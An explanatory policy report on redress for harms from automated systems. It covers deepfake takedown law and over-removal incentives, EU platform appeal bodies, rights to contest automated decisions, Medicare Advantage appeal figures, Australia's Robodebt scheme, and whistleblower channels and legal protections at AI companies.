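A ban can protect people who would never have learned that a fake of them existed. It does not remove images that are already online, so victims still need a takedown channel. A ban works best against a company that sells an app, because a regulator can fine the company or block its access to the market. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. It examined more than 2,000 of them in detail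 and found that 96% targeted women. Someone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it on a home computer after the website that offered it has gone.

Nudification tools are also hard to define. A website that advertises fake nudes is an easy case, but a general image editor can make them too. Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. Techdirt, a technology site, strongly criticises Grok but argues that xAI is right about the law, which the site considers far too broad.

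### False requests and over-removal

Critics of the Take It Down Act fear that people will use it to remove lawful material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the Act encourages platforms to remove material without investigating. A platform has only 48 hours to respond and faces a large fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but it isn't liable if it wrongly removes something in good faith. Pfefferkorn worries most about trans people, sex workers who post consensual images, and political speech that the government dislikes. Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody is treated worse online.

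The Take It Down Act does not give users a way to file a counter-notice when a platform removes their material, so a wrongly accused user depends on whatever appeal the platform offers. Under the DMCA, which covers copyright, users can file a counter-notice, and the platform must then generally restore the material within 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues.

A simple model shows how strong the incentive is. A platform that cares only about money will remove an image when

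p × e × F > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the request is valid, e is the chance that the FTC will penalise the platform for ignoring a valid request, F is the fine, and L is what the platform loses by removing a lawful post. Suppose L is $10 and F is $53,088.

| Chance of a penalty (e) | Platform removes the image if the chance that the request is valid is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% |
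| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 65% |

A platform has reason to remove almost anything reported if a penalty is certain, but it can ignore many valid requests if a penalty is very unlikely. Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with platforms close to the administration, particularly X, facing few consequences. In that case, the Act could cause over-removal on some platforms and neglect on others. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that neglect is a risk because the law's vague requirements let companies do the minimum.

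Supporters of fast removal reasonably reply that wrongly leaving an intimate image up does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful post. A platform can restore a lawful post a week later, but it can't make people forget a nude image they have seen. The Act is also limited to intimate images, so it threatens much less speech than a general power to demand removal would. And a counter-notice on the DMCA model could let an abuser get the image restored and force his victim into court.

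These replies justify acting quickly, but they don't justify denying the user a way to object. A platform could hide the image at once, notify the person who posted it without naming the complainant, and keep the image hidden while someone reviews any objection. This would do the victim little harm, but it would still be bad for someone whose post was urgent, such as a journalist reporting on a politician's conduct the day before an election.

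There is little evidence on how often false requests succeed, but the 2024 audit suggests that they can. Its copyright complaints were filed in the names of invented women with randomly generated addresses. X asked for more information when an early test complaint was too brief, but it removed all 25 images in the main study, evidently without checking identities well enough to discover that the women did not exist. The images did look like the abuse they were reported to be, so the audit does not show that X would remove an ordinary political post as readily.

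Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to include Take It Down requests in their regular transparency reports. A high number of removals could mean either that many victims got help or that many false requests succeeded, so platforms would also need to publish how many requests they rejected, how long removals took, and how many removed images they later restored. Independent reviewers could then check a sample of the decisions, under strict privacy rules, to estimate how many valid requests were rejected and how many false ones were granted.

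## Appealing automated decisions

People can appeal when a platform removes their lawful post after a false complaint, or when software refuses them a benefit, a loan, a treatment or a job. A successful appeal corrects one decision, but it does not necessarily lead anyone to fix the system that made it.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to nearly all online platforms since February 2024, lets social media users appeal moderation decisions. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can use software to help review the complaint, but it cannot rely on software alone to decide, and qualified staff must supervise the review. Someone who reported a harmful post can also complain if the platform leaves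 it up.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an outside body certified by a national regulator, without complaining to the platform first. The platform pays the body's fees, and the user pays nothing or a nominal sum. The platform has to engage in good faith but isn't bound by the ruling, and the user can still go to court. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine certified bodies in eight countries. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work for User Rights, one of these bodies, and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success.

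Free access matters because few people would pay to recover a deleted post. But the user chooses the body that hears the appeal and the platform pays it, so a body could attract more cases by siding with users. Making rulings non-binding limits the harm a biased body could do, but it also lets platforms ignore fair rulings.

The most complete recent figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content, then decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. It does not take cases about impersonation, which may exclude some victims of deepfakes.

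The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of these cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform did not provide the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default without judging who was right.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned in these decisions |
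|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Harmful post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Counting default decisions as overturned would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. User Rights' rate also depends on which cases are included, since it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the legal merits.

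Neither body's overturn rate measures how often platforms make mistakes. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, and three campaign groups supplied more than a third of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content. A platform might therefore have a high overturn rate even if most of its decisions are sound.

People with suspended accounts are the least successful. About 50 of them, or 1% of those with eligible disputes, won after the centre saw the content. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post that led to the suspension, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Some users may have recovered their accounts after a default decision, but the centre does not receive consistent information on what platforms do after its decisions.

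Compliance varies widely between companies. Eder and colleagues report that platforms' final handling of content matched User Rights' conclusions in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of cases involving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Both figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

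RTÉ reported a better figure for Meta, which had carried out about half of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings against it by the end of August 2025, but this covers only the cases in which Meta told the centre what it had done. The three campaign groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech and similar material, and Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform carried out a ruling against it.

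Two of its cases show the difference. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although he had blurred it as the rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026. In the other case, a media charity complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

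Unlike these dispute bodies, Meta's Oversight Board can make rulings on individual posts that bind Meta, unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta funds the board through a trust, which also gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up money. The board chooses only a few cases from the hundreds of thousands of appeals it receives in a year. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta may reject them. The board is therefore better at settling questions that affect many users than at helping any particular person.

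### Benefits, insurance, credit and jobs

Several laws now give people a right to be told that software influenced a decision about them, to receive an explanation, or to ask for human review, but few give them all three.

| Law | Decisions covered | What it gives the person | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Important decisions made solely by automated means | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, with some exceptions | May 2018 |
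| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Important decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Important decisions based on automated profiling | Reasons, correction of data and a fresh evaluation | July 2025 |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | Hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions | Notice that the employer uses AI | January 2026 |
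| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions using automated technology | Notice, correction and human review | January 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement | Notice, an explanation, and a way to opt out or appeal to a human, with exceptions | January 2027 |

The word "solely" is the main weakness of Article 22. A bank could argue that the article does not apply because an employee approved the software's recommendation, even if she approves every recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 by holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is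 not enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a human makes the final decision, but it provides only an explanation, not a new decision. A complaint to a regulator under Article 85 doesn't guarantee one either.

In the United States, a person's rights depend on the type of decision and the state. Lenders in every state must give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal or tell them how to get those reasons, whatever technology the lender uses. Colorado's new law adds rights, but only the state's attorney general can enforce them, so applicants cannot sue under that law if a company ignores them.

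Redress at public agencies also has gaps. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied how North Carolina governs its own use of AI in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. As of 8 September 2026, they found no instrument in effect that gave a benefits claimant an AI-specific right to learn that the state had used AI, challenge its role or have an AI error corrected.

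The state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect. But the document with this instruction says it creates no enforceable right, so claimants can't do anything if an agency doesn't notify them. The state's plan of July 2026 recommends setting up a public feedback channel by December 2026 and disclosing AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. In the plan, the state also promises that AI will not make final decisions on benefits, though this gives claimants no new way to complain.

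North Carolina's claimants can still use the ordinary benefits appeal, which goes to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court. A tribunal that decides whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit can correct a wrong answer whether it came from a person or a computer, which is a good reason to doubt that every claimant needs a separate AI appeal. But Gaikwad and colleagues point out that someone who does not know AI was involved has little reason to question its role. If a hundred claimants lose money because of the same software fault, ordinary hearings may correct a few cases without anyone noticing the shared fault.

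The study covers only the documents in its collection, so a relevant law outside that collection could change the findings. The researchers did not interview benefits claimants, so the study identifies rights missing from the documents but does not measure how many people suffer as a result.

Such protections can also disappear quickly when they are not in a statute. In 2024 the US government told federal agencies to provide notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeal for some uses of AI. Replacement guidance in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. People affected by federal AI systems may therefore be able to appeal without being told why they might need to.

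### What appeals reveal about error rates

Appeal rates and success rates, even together, provide very little evidence of how many decisions are wrong. Organisations often defend their decisions by pointing out that few people appeal, and critics reply that most appeals succeed, but both can be true.

Suppose that 10% of people appeal after a refusal and that 80% of the appeals succeed. Assume too that the appeal rulings are always correct. Of every 100 refusals, 10 lead to an appeal, which shows that eight were wrong and two were right. Nobody has checked the other 90. If all of those were right, the error rate is 8%, and if all were wrong, it is 98%. In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed:

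lowest possible error rate = a × r

highest possible error rate = a × r + (1 − a)

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher success rate raises both limits without narrowing the gap.

One example is Medicare Advantage, which provides private health plans to people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

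| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Insurers wrongly refused between about 380,000 and 4 million requests. Among the large insurers, appeals against Kaiser succeeded least often, but this is not evidence that Kaiser made fewer mistakes, since almost nobody appealed.

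The true figure is probably well inside these limits. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they accept are probably right more often than those they appeal. But some of the sickest patients may be least able to appeal, and the decisions to refuse them could be among the worst mistakes.

An insurer may have followed its rules correctly even when its denial is reversed. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, but the patient still waited for care she was entitled to. The figures also count a partial reversal as a success.

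These figures also do not measure errors by AI. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not separate refusals that involved it from others. In January 2026, the government began a trial in traditional Medicare in six states that uses technology such as AI to review requests for certain treatments. If the published results separated refusals that involved AI from the rest, patients could at least compare how often each kind was overturned on appeal.

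Rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would narrow this range cheaply. If independent doctors reviewed 400 of them and found that 30% were wrong, the estimated error rate across all refusals would be 9.3% + (88.5% × 30%), or about 36%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. This would shrink the range from 88 points to eight, and no patient would have to file a form.

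### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received social security benefits. People who appealed often won, but the government kept using the same unlawful method on everyone else.

The benefit a person could receive depended on her income in each fortnight, which she reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office's records came from employers and usually covered a whole year or period of employment. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains, Robodebt divided the tax office's figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This process was called income averaging.

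Averaging works only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December and nothing from January to June, when she receives benefits and correctly reports no income. Her employer's record covers the whole year, so the system calculates her income as A$500 in each of 26 fortnights. Suppose also that her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

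| January to June | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | A$0 | A$200 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The student owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$2,600 and could add a 10% penalty. Her case would not have been unusual. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable incomes, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

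The system sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, it treated the average as correct and sent a demand for payment. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements that were several years old. Previously, Centrelink staff examined the file and could ask employers for information before deciding that someone owed money. The official inquiry found that the new system moved this work to recipients and aimed to remove human involvement wherever possible, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages on the website of the campaign group Self Employed Australia.

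The government could take repayments from current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors. A person with little money could find it easier to pay than to dispute the debt.

Some people took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt about 29 times. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, made some of these rulings and explained in detail why the method was unlawful. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a ministerial interview published by Australia's Department of Social Services, puts the eventual number of such cases at 424 or more.

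The government neither followed nor appealed these rulings. An appeal would have moved a case to a higher level of the tribunal, where the ruling would have become public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's conclusion that the government avoided bad publicity by not appealing. A complainant who won could escape her own debt, but the next person to receive a letter had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had rejected the method behind it.

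The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the inquiry's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions, telling senior staff about important ones or using them to improve later decisions. Without such a system, even a well-meaning official might have missed the pattern. In the eight-stage model, the appeal reached a decision and a remedy but had no feedback stage.

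The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, was another safeguard that failed. The Ombudsman began to examine Robodebt in early 2017, and the government paused the system that January. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The government then resumed the system. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

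Court action and legal advice ended the scheme, and the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In September 2019 its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. A class action began on 19 November. On 27 November, in Deanna Amato's separate test case, the government accepted a court declaration that her debt was invalid.

By then the Australian government had used Robodebt to unlawfully demand at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The 424 tribunal cases amount to roughly one for every thousand people affected. Appeals had exposed only a tiny share of the unlawful debts, so Robodebt was close to the upper limit in the calculation above.

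The government cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had collected, an average of almost A$2,000 per person. It also agreed to a A$112 million settlement, including legal costs. The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, then uncovered thousands of documents, and the class action reopened.

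In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, A$35 million of which goes to the company that funded the case. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment will be at most about A$3,500.

People who repaid unlawful debts can take A$1,750 without providing evidence, and some others can take A$1,000 if they show they suffered a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment for financial loss or psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt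 from tax*, payments should start before the end of 2026. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and anyone who understood the calculation could see its flaw. The same kind of mistake could go unnoticed for longer in a more complex system. But explaining the calculation would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because the tribunal had already identified the flaw and the government continued the scheme anyway.

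Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would help with any automated system. The government should tell people that it uses automation, explain how it works and give them a clear way to seek a review. Agencies should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection. Important tribunal rulings should go to senior officials and be available to the public.

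The last two changes may matter most. Pausing collection removes the pressure to pay before appealing, and publication lets one person's victory help others. An agency could go further by checking every similar case after a ruling against its method. This would be expensive if the ruling turned out to be wrong, so the agency should be free to appeal promptly instead, but it should have to do one or the other.

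Australian agencies do not seem to have fully learned the lesson. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four of them in 2024 and found that none had a public plan for learning from tribunal rulings. That October, the Department of Social Services announced how it would review debts affected by income apportionment, another method of spreading earnings across time. It chose to follow its own interpretation of the law instead of a tribunal decision from that August.

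### Does human review correct mistakes?

Many of these laws and proposals rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's errors. But a reviewer can simply approve the software's output, which adds human approval without improving the decision.

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed four fifths of the refusals they reconsidered, even though they were reviewing their own work, which suggests that reviewers do sometimes change decisions. But in an appeal, unlike a routine check, somebody has objected and the reviewer may have new medical evidence. The high reversal rate therefore does not show that the same people would have caught the mistakes by glancing at the original refusals.

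Social media companies vary more in how often they correct their own decisions. When User Rights opens a case, it sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can correct its decision before the body rules. Eder and colleagues report that platforms corrected their decisions this way in 35.8% of completed cases. One company corrected more than half of its disputed decisions at this stage, while another corrected about 2%. Their cases may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that a company's willingness to reconsider also affects the rate.

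A recommendation can easily sway people who see it before they decide. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one racial group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were choosing candidates in an experiment rather than hearing appeals, so the result may not fully apply to appeals. It still casts doubt on the idea that adding a person to the original decision will remove the software's bias.

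A reviewer needs access to the original evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to reverse the result. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker warned that staff were not allowed to check Robodebt's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided, according to the inquiry passages that Self Employed Australia reproduces. Under such a restriction, even careful, well-trained staff could approve false debts. It would also help if reviewers reached their own view before seeing the software's result.

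An overturn rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer decides appeals. A reviewer who reverses 80% of decisions might be correcting real mistakes, or she might be reversing most cases without much thought. The organisation can find out by mixing test cases with known answers into her work, such as 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones, and counting how many of each she reverses.

| | Wrong refusals reversed, of 100 | Correct refusals reversed, of 100 | Overall overturn rate |
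|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Suppose two reviewers each overturn half of the decisions they review, but Reviewer A is usually right and Reviewer B is right no more often than chance. Testing them on cases with known answers would reveal the difference, and the same test would work on an AI reviewer. Independent experts would have to settle the answers beforehand, because an insurer or agency that chose them itself could build its own mistakes into the test.

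## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

People harmed by an automated system usually can't see what its owners knew. For example, people who received Robodebt letters did not know that government lawyers had warned about the scheme in 2014. If an insider had disclosed the warning in 2015, people might have had grounds to dispute their debts years earlier.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine an AI company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. The victims of a later attack would have no way to learn of the tests.

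People harmed by an AI system can't start a whistleblower complaint themselves. They depend on an employee they don't know to report the problem. An employee deciding whether to report bears the whole risk of retaliation, including losing their job, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### From a manager to the press

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an employee who thinks a model is unsafe would normally start with her manager or colleagues. If that fails, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance staff consult experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern. Otherwise, they can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board.

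OpenAI handles reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or deliberate breaches of its safety rules, more formally than AI safety concerns. Investigators gather documents and interview people. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns and states that its review of them is not a formal investigation. An employee worried about a launch next week might therefore hear nothing until after the product is released.

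She can also go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI. The press is usually the last resort.

| Where she takes the concern | Who decides what to do | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager | Company policy, and the law for some subjects |
| Internal hotline | Compliance staff, then senior leaders or a board committee | The same, plus anonymity if she wants it |
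| Regulator, attorney general or Congress | The authority | Whistleblower laws, depending on the subject and the state |
| Press | Editors | Very little in the United States; some in the EU |

In the EU, the law may protect someone who goes public if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if the danger is imminent, or if going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead someone to destroy the evidence.

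A company's whistleblowing policy does not create enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders. Most US technology companies also employ people "at will", which means they can generally dismiss employees without giving a reason.

### What happened to 30 well-known whistleblowers

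*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to answer 58 questions about each case.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) definitely faced retaliation. The sources are unclear about three others, so the share could be as high as 67%. At least six whistleblowers were unjustly dismissed, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half of the 30.

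Half of the whistleblowers took their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% took their last one outside. Of the 17 whose expectations Beri and Baker could determine, 12 had doubted that anyone would act. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two later lost it.

All of these figures are affected by how Beri and Baker chose their cases. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. Everyone in the sample succeeded in exposing the wrongdoing. A case rarely becomes famous if a manager listens and fixes the problem, so these lists would show people moving from internal to external channels even if internal channels usually worked. Beri and Baker also cite a study without this bias towards famous cases, and it found the same shift.

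The retaliation rate could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story, or too low, because the lists leave out people whose employers frightened them into silence. With only 30 cases, chance alone could also move it by about 17 percentage points either way. Beri and Baker attribute the low rate of anonymity partly to their sampling, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

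One proposal is an AI whistleblower office that would pay people a share of any fine their information leads to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays 10% to 30%. It received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, reports that SEC awards then fell steeply to $60 million in 2025. Such a scheme also pays nothing for revealing a danger that breaks no law, because there is no fine to share.

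### What company hotlines show

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such hotlines.

A high number of reports could mean that a company has many problems, or that it hears about problems early enough to fix them. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer and less costly government fines and major lawsuits. In a press release from NAVEX Global (2019) about an earlier draft, Welch concluded that more reports suggest a healthier workplace culture.

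The study controlled for other differences between firms, but it can't prove that the reports prevented fines. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and obey the law. NAVEX Global sells hotlines, so it benefits from the finding. The researchers also could not read what employees had written.

Most of the reports had little to do with the dangers that worry AI safety staff. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety, and fewer than 1% concerned accounting. A hotline that handles bullying complaints well may still fail an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, especially if the chief executive wants to release it. Fewer fines are also not evidence that companies treated whistleblowers well.

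Beri and Baker saw mainly concerns that companies had failed to resolve, while Stubben and Welch saw only concerns reported to a hotline. So neither study shows how likely a particular company is to fix a problem or punish the employee who raises it. But the hotline study gives companies good reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news.

### The AI companies' own systems

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing equity (a financial stake in the company) that they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

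The threat of losing a sum this large can silence people even if the company is unlikely to take it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. The next month, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, as the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes.

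OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign for published policies in July 2025, the other five companies it was following (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI) had not published one. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

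Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing serious risks from its models. An employee who suspects fraud would need a separate, unpublished policy. OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs by the end of that month. Mistral had not published its policy as of December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

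OpenAI's first policy gave its legal team a large role in handling reports. Company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the employee, and may later have to defend the company if she claims retaliation. They can also try to keep an investigation secret by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. This is a realistic worry, since the law firm Debevoise advises companies that hiring outside lawyers may strengthen privilege claims, as well as make an investigation more independent.

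OpenAI's new policy puts Compliance in charge, which AIWI considers an improvement. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives, and it found no way for an employee to appeal. Anthropic sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer's behaviour. The officer should understand the technical issues better than a lawyer, but he is a senior member of the company that a report may embarrass.

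A published policy doesn't show how a company treats the people who use it. On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks for figures on reports, outcomes and retaliation, including how many people leave after reporting. It cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some whistleblowing statistics. None of the six AI companies AIWI rated published any at the time, though Anthropic has since committed to monitoring its system.

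AI company employees' views on raising concerns remain mostly unknown. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous survey for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers their concerns, the obstacles to raising them and the channels available. Recruitment was still under way in June 2026, and AIWI does not appear to have published any results.

In earlier interviews, AIWI found that many insiders did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system, but it gives no figures. One insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences", which would be harder to prove than a dismissal. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and the people who spoke to it may be unusually worried, so these accounts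 do not show how common such fears are.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whistleblowers monthly updates and report to their directors every quarter. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice.

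The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

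In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive protects current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and others. The AI Office opened a secure online reporting tool in November 2025, but people who used it before Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026 could not rely on that article for protection.

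The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had adopted neither by August 2026 and does not appear to have adopted either since.

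The bill's main advance is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of illegal conduct. Consider three concerns that an employee might take to the state's attorney general:

- **Hiring software rejects older applicants.** Age discrimination is already illegal, so California's general law protects her.
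- **A companion chatbot seems to make some teenagers more depressed.** If this breaks no clear law, the general law may not protect her. SB 53 won't help either, unless the danger counts as a catastrophic risk.
- **A model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.** Bullock and Arnold's imaginary attack would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage, which is also well below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion.

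California's law is therefore weakest for harm that is serious but scattered, or that lawmakers have not yet considered. New York's general law is better because it also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Article 87 of the AI Act has a similar gap. The Act's high-risk rules have not taken effect yet, so an employee who finds biased hiring software now may have no breach of them to report. She could still be protected if the software broke another EU law that the Directive covers, such as data protection law.

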